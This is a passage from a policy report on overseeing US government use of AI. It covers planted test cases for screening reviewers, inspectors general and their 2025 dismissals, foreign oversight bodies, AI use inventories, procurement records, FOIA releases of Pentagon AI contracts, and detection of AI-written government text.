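1. A team outside the agency, ideally with former analysts on it, writes realistic violations involving invented people. It should include crude cases, cases with a false purpose and cases split over several sessions.
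2. The team gives a witness a commitment to each planted case, like those the judges post in Frankle and colleagues' system for secret court orders. Otherwise, an agency whose real violation came to light could say that it had been a test.
3. The team mixes the planted cases with the real sessions before screening begins, without telling the reviewers which they are.
4. Afterwards, the inspector counts how many the reviewers caught, reports the result for each type of case, and leaves the planted cases out of the agency's own figures.

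If the reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted cases, the true catch rate for cases of that type is probably between 83 and 94 per cent. If they catch 18 of 20, the range is about 70 to 97 per cent, so a small test gives a much less precise estimate.

Reporting each type separately matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the reviewers catch 92 of 100 crude cases, 55 of 100 with a false purpose and 8 of 100 in which the work is split. The average is 52 per cent, but an agency that split its work would go undetected more than nine times in ten.

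The catch rate also helps the inspector estimate how many violations the reviewers missed. Suppose they confirm 45 real violations in a year. With a catch rate of 90 per cent, the true total is probably about 50, but with 8 per cent it is probably more than 500. The estimate depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real violations, and no team can imitate a trick it has not thought of. New cases should therefore draw on every real violation that comes to light by other means, such as a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

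Almost every witness the inspector general interviewed wanted a practice version of the FBI's search system, where staff could learn without breaking any rules. Filling it with invented people would also let a team create convincing planted cases without looking up anybody real. The FBI's current system cannot support a practice version.

### Sending flags to a court or committee

Forethought proposes automatically flagging suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body, such as the FISA court or a congressional committee. An agency's own staff might ignore a flag or explain it away.

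Existing law requires similar reports. Rule 13(b) of the FISA court's procedures requires the government to disclose every violation it discovers, and the Justice Department includes the FBI's improper searches in its twice-yearly reports to Congress. The 2024 law also requires the FBI to promptly notify congressional leaders and the member concerned when it searches for a member of Congress, unless the director decides that this would impede an investigation. But for each of these reports, an official must first recognise that there is something to report. FBI staff used the participants filter for an unknown length of time before anyone told the court. With automatic flagging, the software would notify the agency and the outside body at the same time.

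Sending every flag in full would overwhelm the recipient. In the example, 100,890 flags a year come to about 276 a day, far too many for the FISA court's eleven judges. Even after an AI reviewer's second reading, about five a day would remain.

1. The software sends the outside body each flagged session's risk score and, as a guard against tampering, its hash.
2. Security-cleared staff who work for the outside body read the highest-scoring sessions and a random selection of the others.
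3. The agency has ten days to explain any session they question, and must produce the case file.
4. The staff either close the case or pass it to the judges or committee members.
5. The outside body publishes the yearly number of flags, sessions read and confirmed violations, along with the results of the planted tests.

The staff in the second step should not work for the agency, because whoever sorts the flags decides what the judges see. These staff would also need clear limits on what they could do with the private information in the sessions.

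The FISA court can refuse to renew a surveillance programme or order changes to it, but its authority comes from FISA, so Congress would have to pass a new law before the court could supervise the analysis of purchased data. A congressional committee can ask about any use of AI within its remit but usually cannot order an agency to stop.

The response can also be slow even when notice is quick. The Justice Department promptly told the FISA court about the participants filter, but the FBI kept it running until early the next year while lawyers worked out whether using it counted as a search. Congress could require an agency to suspend a flagged use until it has answered the outside body's questions. More than half the flags in the example are still false after two rounds of screening, so this rule would regularly interrupt lawful work unless it applied only to the most serious cases.

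## Inspectors general and other independent inspectors

Someone has to read the sessions that random samples and software pick out. That person must be able to access the agency's systems, understand what a model did there, and report bad news without losing their job. The closest American equivalents are the inspectors general. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, every large federal department has an inspector general who audits and investigates it from inside.

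### What the Inspector General Act provides

The president appoints these inspectors with the Senate's consent. The Act requires the president to choose them for integrity and ability, without regard to party. They work under the general supervision of the department's head, who ordinarily may not stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena.

The Inspector General Act gives inspectors general access to all of their department's records, but their right to sensitive ones has been disputed. From 2010 the FBI's lawyers held back wiretap and grand jury material from the Justice Department's inspector general until they had reviewed it, and in 2015 the department's legal office ruled that he had no right to some of it. Congress overrode that ruling in 2016. A statute now limits an inspector general's access only if it does so expressly, so an inspector general can demand an agency's AI logs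 if the agency kept them.

Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from companies, such as an AI supplier's bills and any prompts it has stored. Most cannot force people outside the government to testify, though the Pentagon's inspector general can.

Inspectors general report both to the department's head and to Congress. Twice a year, each one writes a report, which the head must pass to Congress within 30 days and may comment on but not change. For a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the inspector general can send the head a "seven-day letter", which the head must forward to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general rarely send one, partly because the threat of it usually gets the department's attention.

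### When the head of a department can stop an inquiry

Unlike most department heads, the Secretary of Defense can stop the department's inspector general from pursuing an inquiry that needs access to operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, some criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The heads of the Justice, Homeland Security and Treasury departments, the director of the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence have similar powers over their own inspectors general.

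The Secretary of Defense could block an inquiry into whether the Pentagon had used a model to profile Americans, because it would almost certainly involve "intelligence matters". The Secretary would also be either the official who approved the profiling or that official's boss. By law, Congress must be told of each use of this power, generally in a notice that the inspector general sends within 30 days, so a committee that received one would at least know where to look. Few uses are publicly known. One was in 1998, when Attorney General Janet Reno relied on the Justice Department's version of the power to delay a report on the CIA and cocaine trafficking while a drug investigation was still running.

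Several inspectors general share responsibility for the intelligence agencies. The NSA and the CIA each have a Senate-confirmed inspector general, and the one in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence handles matters that involve more than one agency. The Justice Department's inspector general covers the FBI, and Homeland Security's covers Immigration and Customs Enforcement. If Homeland Security staff gave travel records to a Pentagon office, which ran them through a contractor's model, at least two inspectors general would each oversee part of what happened.

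### How an inspector general caught the FBI

A national security letter is a demand for phone, internet, bank or credit records that the FBI can send to a company without asking a judge. The company is usually forbidden to tell the customer, so the people affected cannot complain. Congress loosened the conditions for these letters in 2001, and the number of requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 56,000 in 2004. In 2006 Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to find out how the FBI was using them.

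Fine's staff visited four field offices, in New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco. They pulled 77 investigation files, read the 293 letters in them, and compared what they found with the central database the FBI used to produce its figures for Congress.

His March 2007 report identified 22 possible violations in those 293 letters, or 7.5 per cent, spread over 17 of the 77 files. Some were mistakes by companies that had sent more than the FBI asked for. The field offices had reported none of the 22, and the entire FBI had reported only 26 possible violations for 2003 through 2005. The files also contained about 17 per cent more letters than the database showed for them, so Congress had been getting numbers that were too low.

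Fine also found that a headquarters unit had sent phone companies more than 700 letters. In them, the unit claimed an emergency, often when there was none, and promised subpoenas that nobody had requested. The FBI banned these letters and built a new tracking system.

The 293 letters came from four of the FBI's 56 offices, so they were not a random sample. If they had been, the true rate of violations would probably lie between 5 and 11 per cent. Even without a precise rate, the review showed that self-reporting was missing most violations. It succeeded largely because the staff chose the files themselves and checked one set of records against another, though Fine also had an order from Congress and a year to finish. An inspector of government AI could use the same method, starting from an agency's case files and asking for the matching log entries.

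### The dismissals of January 2025

President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that the dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet departments with inspectors general. According to Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the agencies then cut off the dismissed officials' access to devices, networks and buildings.

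The president may remove an inspector general for almost any reason, but must tell Congress 30 days beforehand. In 2022 Congress also required the notice to give detailed reasons specific to the case. It did so after Trump's 2020 removal of Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, who had alerted Congress to the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. In 2025 Trump removed inspectors general without giving Congress the notice or the reasons.

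Eight of the 17 sued. On 24 September 2025, eight months after the dismissals, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that President Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, CBS News reported. But she refused to reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could send Congress the proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. She postponed deciding whether they were owed anything else, such as the back pay they sought, until the Supreme Court ruled in a related case. That ruling came in June 2026, and in July she told both sides to prepare their arguments for a final judgment.

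Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump dismissed as the Interior Department's inspector general, told GovExec (2025) that the court's recognition of a violation still mattered in "a nation of laws" and that he hoped it would lead to better protection. The Act protects an inspector general for 30 days at most. Fine's review took about a year, so a president who disliked the likely findings of a similar review could lawfully replace the inspector general leading it long before it finished.

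An inspector general's office can keep working after it loses its head, because the auditors and investigators stay. The Justice Department's office published its review of FBI searches later in 2025, although its head was one of the two inspectors general Trump had spared. The choice of successor also matters. Between March and May 2025, Trump nominated replacements for four of the eight inspectors general who had sued. His nominee for the Labor Department, Anthony D'Esposito, had been a Republican congressman until that January. The Act requires inspectors general to be chosen without regard to party, but only the Senate's vote enforces this.

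A government can also weaken inspectors by withholding their funding. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that coordinates the inspectors general, and the website that publishes their reports went offline. The budget office released some of the money after senators from the president's party objected.

### An oversight board with one member

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has five seats, on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. The board reviews counterterrorism programmes, including secret ones, and advises on them. In January 2025 the White House asked its three Democratic members to resign within two days. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, did not resign, and the White House then fired them (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*,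 2025). Felten is a computer scientist, and few American intelligence overseers have that expertise.

The board needs three members to act officially (EPIC, 2025), but it was left with one, the Republican Beth Williams.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had written the FISA court's 2009 order on the NSA's alert list, ordered their reinstatement. The D.C. Circuit suspended his ruling on 1 July (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025)). That October it postponed the case until the Supreme Court had decided the related case that Reyes was also waiting for (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025)). The appeal still seemed to be undecided on 13 November 2026, when the Brennan Center published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James 2026),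 which urges the judges to side with the two members.

The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board have continued working, and in April 2026 they published the report on Section 702 that called the privacy risk from the FBI's unlogged search filter probably minimal. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) says the report largely praised the programme, weeks before the law was due to lapse, and that civil liberties groups doubted its findings. The staff may well have been right about the filter, but outsiders have less reason to trust this report than the board's earlier work, because its title page lists a single member and nobody from the other party was there to dissent.

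### What the Supreme Court decided

In the related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any of the causes the law required. The Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 on 29 June 2026. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises that power on the president's behalf. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect such commissioners from being fired at will.

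The oversight board can still argue that its members are protected from removal, because the Court declined to decide about offices that hold no executive power. The Court said the trade commission held such power because it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the board does none of these. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* describes the board's task as analysing counterterrorism actions and reporting on them. But the board sits inside the executive branch, and its founding statute does not restrict removal. Judges would have to infer a protection that Congress never wrote down, and the Supreme Court is plainly hostile to such protections.

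The ruling changes the law less for inspectors general, because the president never needed cause to remove them. But government lawyers can now argue that even a 30-day wait interferes with removal at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the decision raises the question of whether Congress may impose any removal procedures on "inferior officers", who work under a superior other than the president. Inspectors general may belong to that group. The Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors on the same day, but it relied on the Fed's distinct history, and a new AI inspector would have no such history.

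The safest assumption is therefore that a president can dismiss any inspector inside the executive branch at will. Congress can still make dismissal more awkward. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including Senate confirmation and a quorum rule, which stops a commission from acting with too few members. A quorum rule suits a regulator that Congress wants to restrain, but it harms a watchdog. The oversight board had four sitting members in January 2025, so removing any two was enough to stop it from acting.

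Congress could instead apply the rule to the agency being inspected. A statute might provide that an agency's permission to use frontier AI on residents' records lapses if the inspector's post has been without a Senate-confirmed holder for 60 days. A president who removed the inspector would then lose a use of AI he wanted unless the Senate confirmed a successor in time. Courts have not tested such a clause, and it would let a hostile Senate block lawful AI use by refusing to confirm anyone.

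### Inspectors in Britain, the Netherlands and Norway

Other democracies have put their inspectors further from the government or closer to the computers, and sometimes both.

| Body | How members get and keep the job | What it can open | Technical expertise | Do its decisions bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | The prime minister appoints senior judges whom the heads of the judiciary recommend; early removal normally needs a vote of both Houses of Parliament | Any system or record it needs; it normally arranges visits in advance | An advisory panel of outside technologists, plus its own inspectors | A refusal to approve a warrant does; inspection findings do not |
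| TIB (Netherlands) | The government appoints three members from parliament's nominations, at least two of them experienced judges | The requests for permission that ministers have approved; it does not inspect | The third member has usually been a technologist | Yes |
| CTIVD (Netherlands) | The government appoints members from parliament's nominations | Both intelligence services' systems, directly and without an appointment | Technical staff | Rulings on complaints do, as do some orders since 2024; most reports do not |
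| EOS Committee (Norway) | Parliament elects seven members for up to five years | The services' computer systems and premises, including on unannounced visits | Technologists in its secretariat | No, except its decisions about what it needs to see |

British law requires officials to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner access to any system he asks for. If an agency ignores his inspectors, his judges can refuse its next warrant. The right of access did not help while MI5 knew of its failings and did not disclose them, because inspectors who visit by arrangement tend to look at what they already know about. The Home Secretary also controls the budget of the commissioner's office.

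The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. The TIB decides whether a minister's permission for hacking, interception and similar methods is lawful, and the services may not go ahead if it decides the permission is unlawful. The CTIVD then examines what the services do, and can search their systems without help from their staff. Its complaints division can also order the services to destroy data, a power no American inspector general has. It used this power in 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, on five bulk datasets that the services had kept unlawfully.

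Norway's EOS Committee answers to parliament and does not approve operations in advance. Its staff search the intelligence and security services' systems themselves. Officials must by law comply with the committee's decisions about access, even if they record an objection, though a special procedure covers disputes over the military intelligence service's most sensitive files. The committee can usually only criticise what it finds, but for bulk collection from cables that cross the border, it can ask an Oslo court to order the military intelligence service to stop.

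Direct access is the feature most worth copying for AI. An inspector who used the FBI's search system every week would probably have learned of the unlogged filter sooner than the Justice Department's lawyers, who cannot log in to the system. The protections against dismissal are harder to copy after *Slaughter*. In the United States, an inspector could have comparable job security only by working for Congress or the courts.

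### Who could inspect government AI

| Option | Access | Skill | Independence | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing inspectors general, with engineers added | Strong by law, unless the department's head invokes national security | Good at audits and interviews; short of AI engineers | Moderate | Weak: 30 days' notice, which a president has ignored without consequence |
| Government Accountability Office | Good in civilian agencies; disputed in intelligence | Better, with a science and technology team | Strong against the president; less so against the majority in Congress | Strong: only Congress can remove its head |
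| Special inspector general for AI | As wide as Congress makes it, across departments | Could hire specialists from the start | Moderate | Weak, and the office usually expires |
| Cleared private auditors | Whatever the contract and their clearances allow | Potentially the best | Depends on who hires and pays them | Weak: the government can end the contract or withdraw the clearances |

Adding engineers to existing offices would be quickest, because it needs money more than new law. Recruitment is difficult because the top of the general federal pay scale is just under $200,000, and AI companies pay experienced engineers several times that. Forethought suggests bringing technical experts into Congress through fellowships, and inspectors general could borrow people in the same way. Even five engineers who could write queries, rerun a logged task and recognise a program written by a model would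 expand what an office of several hundred auditors can find. They would not help if the Secretary of Defense stopped an inquiry.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has the best protection. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early, for specified causes or by impeachment. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. The office can therefore examine an agency but cannot order it to stop anything. This limit matters little for an inspector, since inspectors general cannot give such orders either.

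The office's main problem is its limited access to intelligence records. It can sue an agency that withholds records, but not if the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The Justice Department has long maintained that the office has no authority to review intelligence work. Forethought wants Congress to expand the office's capacity to audit AI in national security, but more auditors would achieve little unless Congress also gave them a clear right to the records. The office mostly investigates what congressional committees request, so a Congress loyal to the president may never ask it to investigate.

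A special inspector general covers one subject across departments. Congress created one in 2008 to track American reconstruction money in Afghanistan through the Pentagon, the State Department and USAID, and his reports were often scathing. This model fits a task that passes between Homeland Security, the Pentagon and a contractor. But the inspector would be part of the executive branch and could be dismissed as easily as the 17 inspectors general fired in 2025.

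*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for private auditors. It concerns audits of AI companies, but several of its ideas would also apply to agencies. Auditors would see confidential material on site under strict non-disclosure terms, choose their own methods, and attach conditions to each finding so that it expires when the system changes. An agency that connected its model to a new database in June could then no longer cite a clean report from May.

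Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor can rule out significant deception by the audited organization only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. An agency would have more ways to deceive auditors than a company would, because it owns the building and controls the security clearances. Private auditors working today would be checking a description that the agency wrote, roughly as the FISA court did with the alert list.

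The proposal would bar shopping for a lenient auditor, require disclosure of financial ties and impose waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. For government work, a simpler safeguard is to have someone other than the audited agency hire the auditor. The Pentagon's inspector general already hires private accounting firms to help audit the department's finances, and the Pentagon failed each of its first seven full audits, from 2018 to 2024. Contractors can evidently report failures when the office they audit doesn't hire them.

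Protection from dismissal should be the most important criterion for choosing an inspector when the president's own appointees might break the promise. The Government Accountability Office, using cleared private engineers under contract, is therefore the best place for an AI inspector, provided that Congress passes a law giving it access to intelligence records. Passing that law could take years. Until then, engineers in the inspectors general's offices would catch careless breaches and some deliberate ones, but they would be least reliable against a breach that the White House wanted.

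### What the agencies object to

A dozen inspectors who read files on the agency's own computers, with every opened file logged, would add little to the risk of leaks that thousands of cleared employees already create. Agencies have argued against outside inspectors for decades on the grounds that each extra person with access to secrets might leak them or be recruited by a foreign service, and a log of everything an intelligence office asks its AI would be unusually valuable to steal. But the largest known leaks of recent years came from the government's own workforce, including Snowden, the soldier Chelsea Manning and the airman Jack Teixeira, partly because insiders vastly outnumber inspectors.

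Foreign partners pose a more awkward problem, because intelligence services share material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on, and a partner might send less if it thought outsiders would read it. Agencies could treat the inspector as part of the receiving government. Norway and the Netherlands broadly do this, and both still exchange intelligence with their allies. An inspector checking whether a model profiled residents also seldom needs to know which foreign service supplied a file.

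Some evidence supports the complaint about speed. The Dutch services said that the TIB's prior approval was too rigid for investigating foreign hackers, who switch servers faster than officials can file requests. In 2024 a temporary law let the services follow such a target to new servers without seeking the TIB's approval each time. In exchange, the CTIVD gained the power to watch these operations as they happened and order them to stop. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, had resigned in 2022 because he thought the plan weakened oversight too much. AI can complete thousands of steps while a judge reads one request, so supervising routine work during and after use is probably more practical than approving it in advance. Prior approval could then be kept for searches on named people and for the largest analyses.

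The last objection is that independent inspectors are undemocratic. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court argued that officials must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people, and an inspector whom voters didn't choose and the president can't remove seems to escape that accountability. The argument is strong against officials who make policy, but an inspector who only reads records and reports on them leaves every decision with the president. Voters can't hold a president responsible for surveillance they don't know about, and an inspector who answers to that president may not be free to tell them about it.

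## Finding uses that were never declared

An inspector who can open every log an agency hands over still sees only the systems the agency has declared. If an agency runs twelve AI systems and declares eleven, the inspector could read every session and verify every hash in the eleven logs but would have no way to find a violation in the twelfth. Comparing a log with the supplier's bills can reveal missing entries, but only if the inspector knows which supplier to ask.

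Evidence of an undeclared use therefore has to come from outside the logs. It might be a payment, a document a court forces the agency to release, a change in how the agency writes, or a witness. Reporters, auditors and researchers have tried using all of these to find undeclared uses in the US government. They start from the government's lists of AI uses, because a use counts as undeclared only if it is missing from a list that should include it.

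### The official inventories

A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law require US federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers uses that agencies are planning, testing or running, and those they have recently retired. Agencies must include both AI they built and AI they bought, even if it is only one feature of a larger system. They send the list to OMB and post a public version.

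Agencies may report twenty common uses as a group, without describing each one. These include summarising long reports, generating code and searching the agency's own information. An office that compiles files on residents might use a model for the same tasks. Agencies must still report "high-impact" uses separately. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, but each agency judges for itself whether a use qualifies.

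The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit an inventory, so the public inventories cannot show whether the Pentagon is keeping its promise to OpenAI. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. They may also keep an entry off the public list if freedom-of-information law would let them withhold it, though OMB forbids withholding an entry to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment.

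National security agencies used to have a similar duty under the Biden administration's 2024 framework, which, according to DataGuidance, required them to inventory their high-impact uses every year. The Department of Defense (2024) said it was keeping an internal inventory. The White House memorandum that replaced the framework in June 2026 calls for a new policy with "reporting requirements", but it also orders a classified annex, so the public may never see all the rules. An inspector with security clearance should ask whether the department still keeps its inventory.

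The latest inventory contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That article reports a 105 per cent increase over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70 per cent. The larger figure is based on an early count of 1,757 uses for 2024, and the smaller one is consistent with the final count of 2,133 that FedScoop reported elsewhere.

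Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government used. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase from the final 2024 count. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much and that it had begun reporting research projects it previously left out. An entry can also represent either a small experiment or a chatbot that 10,000 employees use every day.

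Auditors have repeatedly found the lists incomplete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 15 of the 20 inventories it examined had incomplete or inaccurate data. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. Officials there could not explain the delay because the staff responsible had changed and left few records.

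The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department did not initially report 66 of its AI uses, including facial recognition at the immigration agency ICE, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the department had no formal process for identifying its AI uses and checking what it reported.

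Reporters have sometimes revealed a use of AI before it appeared in the inventory. Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets ICE officers identify people from their faces or fingerprints. The news site 404 Media revealed the app on 26 June 2025, citing a leaked email to ICE staff, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) says the department first listed the app seven months later, in January 2026, and gave May 2025 as the date when officers began using it.

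Entries in government AI inventories can be wrong or disappear. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed an ICE translation tool as not yet in use. In July it corrected the entry to say that ICE had been using the tool since June 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department also deleted a customer service tool from the list without explanation, and removed the safeguards section from its entry on a licence plate reader. FedScoop also noticed that the Justice Department's 2023 inventory listed the FBI's use of Amazon's image recognition software, but its 2024 inventory did not.

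An agency can also declare a system but classify it as not high-impact. ICE uses a Palantir tool called ELITE to find leads for enforcement. The department decided that ELITE was not high-impact because it outputs only addresses, which officers use to help make decisions. Agencies across the government made the same judgment about 110 uses that were presumed to be high-impact. The test is whether a system's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventories at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this test was "extremely narrow". Almost any surveillance tool could avoid the high-impact label as long as a person makes the final decision.

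Many of these gaps look like disorganisation. The inventories are still useful because they give reporters names, suppliers and dates to check, and because an agency that omits a system has to explain the omission if the system comes to light. But an inventory alone rarely reveals what it omits.

### Purchasing records

An agency that buys a model usually leaves a record of the payment. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract under which OpenAI provided "AI platform training" to the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command, whose leader traditionally also heads the NSA. The contract was active on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use its services.

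The contract does not prove that the announcement was false, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, and the published description mentions only training. But the contract was relevant to a public argument about who in the Pentagon was using OpenAI's products, and the only human-written discussion of it that Poulson could find was a LinkedIn post by a company that analyses government purchasing. The contract had also paid OpenAI about 75 per cent more than the $2 million the government had by then committed under the well-known agreement worth "up to $200 million".

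Poulson blames this partly on the databases. USASpending.gov, the main public site for federal spending, does not cover other-transaction agreements, which the Pentagon favours for AI. A second database did cover them, but in February the government began redirecting visitors from there to a site that requires a login to see the records. The government also limited how quickly outsiders can download records in bulk, which makes it harder to search for patterns across thousands of contracts.

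The databases also contain false entries. Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, inserted two fake $1 payments to OpenAI to demonstrate a weakness and told the authorities, but the entries were still there when Poulson wrote. Years earlier, Poulson had found a fake $1 billion payment from Palantir to itself. A reporter who finds a suspicious payment should confirm it with the agency or the company before treating it as evidence of a secret programme.

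Even accurate purchasing records show only who received money. If an integrator includes a model in its own product, the record may name only the integrator. If an agency switches on an AI feature in software it already licenses, there may be no new purchase to record, and an agency that downloads an open-weight model pays nobody for it. Purchasing records are most useful for identifying which contracts to request.

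### What the Pentagon released in September 2026

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records and sue if an agency withholds them improperly. The Intercept sued the Pentagon with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, though the Pentagon had blacked out much of the text. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later changes to them.

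The agreements involved much more than selling software. The companies were to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", take part in simulated crises with the Pentagon, and forecast the risks of their own future models. The Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on military missions. In return, the companies would comment on its AI strategy and brief it on what their models could do. Later versions added more work, but the Pentagon withheld the descriptions of that work, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

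Only one of the released contracts, the OpenAI agreement of 27 February 2026, covered classified networks. It allows OpenAI's engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, which run military operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which might cover how anyone would check OpenAI's limits, but the Pentagon blacked out all of it. The released Google and xAI documents had no such section, but those companies' contracts for classified networks, which the Pentagon had not yet released, may have one.

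The release also started a dispute about what OpenAI had agreed to. One document, labelled version P00003, required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". On 6 February, both sides signed a separate page in which OpenAI accepted an expanded version P00003. Together, the two documents suggested that OpenAI had promised the Pentagon models that would rarely refuse a request.

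The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the document with the refusal clause was final, the government gave several conflicting answers.

1. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version.
2. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
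3. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that it might be a draft but said he was not sure what it was. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.
4. Days later the lawyer said it "was not the final version" and that the correct document would follow, but gave no date.
5. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI's spokesman was more definite, saying that the Pentagon had proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the final agreement left it out. That is plausible, since an office preparing hundreds of pages could easily include the wrong file. The Pentagon spokesman's statement is narrower, because it could be true even if an earlier contract, no longer active, had contained the phrase. The February 27 agreement has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, but the Pentagon blacked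 out its text.

Outsiders therefore could not establish which contract was in force, even with a lawsuit, a signed page and access to the government's lawyer. An inspector should get the signed text from each party separately and compare the copies before checking anything else. The parties could also publish a cryptographic commitment to each clause on the day they sign, using the hashing method that Frankle and colleagues proposed for secret court orders. Anyone could then check that a clause the government later released came from the signed version, even if it kept other clauses secret.

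Freedom-of-information requests are also slow, and the requester has to describe the records, which is easier for a contract that both sides have announced than for a programme nobody has heard of. Forethought suggests sending systematic requests for purchasing records, decisions to deploy AI and usage logs, and tracking new orders and directives automatically. Routine requests across many agencies might uncover a system that no reporter would have thought to ask about, although agencies can withhold classified records.

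### Traces in published writing

Language models tend to leave recognisable patterns in their text, so researchers can look for AI use without the agency's help. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested this on 3,068 public documents from four American and six Chinese sources. They compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with those from 2021, before AI chatbots were widely used.

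They ran the documents through Pangram, a commercial detector. It divides a document into passages, classifies each one as AI-written or not, and reports the share of the text classified as AI-written. In 2021 that share was close to zero for every source. By 2026, four of the ten sources had a statistically significant amount of AI writing. The share averaged 7 per cent for the Chinese sources and 5 per cent for the American ones. The table gives the results for all four American sources and two of the Chinese ones.

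| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average share flagged as AI-written | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
| US Federal Register, documents mentioning AI | 86 | No sign of AI writing | Not applicable |
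| White House science office | 5 | No sign of AI writing | Not applicable |

An average of 10 per cent could mean that AI wrote a tenth of every essay in *Military Review*, or that it wrote three or four essays almost entirely. Serving officers and outside researchers write for the journal, so some of them may have used a chatbot at home. The White House result is weak evidence because it rests on five documents. If AI had written one in ten of the office's documents, a random sample of five would contain no AI-written documents 59 per cent of the time.

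The detector can also miss AI text that writers have reworded, and it may perform worse on kinds of writing it was not trained on. The near-zero results for 2021 show that Pangram rarely mistook older official writing for AI. But there is little independent evidence of how well it works in Chinese, which weakens the comparison between the two countries. Pangram's maker also helped fund the study.

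A larger problem for detecting surveillance is that its results seldom appear in press releases. The method would miss an office that used a model to profile a million people and published nothing, but would clearly detect one that used the same model only to polish its announcements. Atkinson and O'Bryan accept that their method cannot support strong conclusions by itself, and suggest using it to decide where to look more closely.

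It could also test some official statements. The Small Business Administration told GAO that it had paused all AI use in March 2025, apart from seven small trials. If the share of AI-written text in its publications had risen sharply since then, auditors would have good reason to investigate how those publications were written.

### Staff who report what they see

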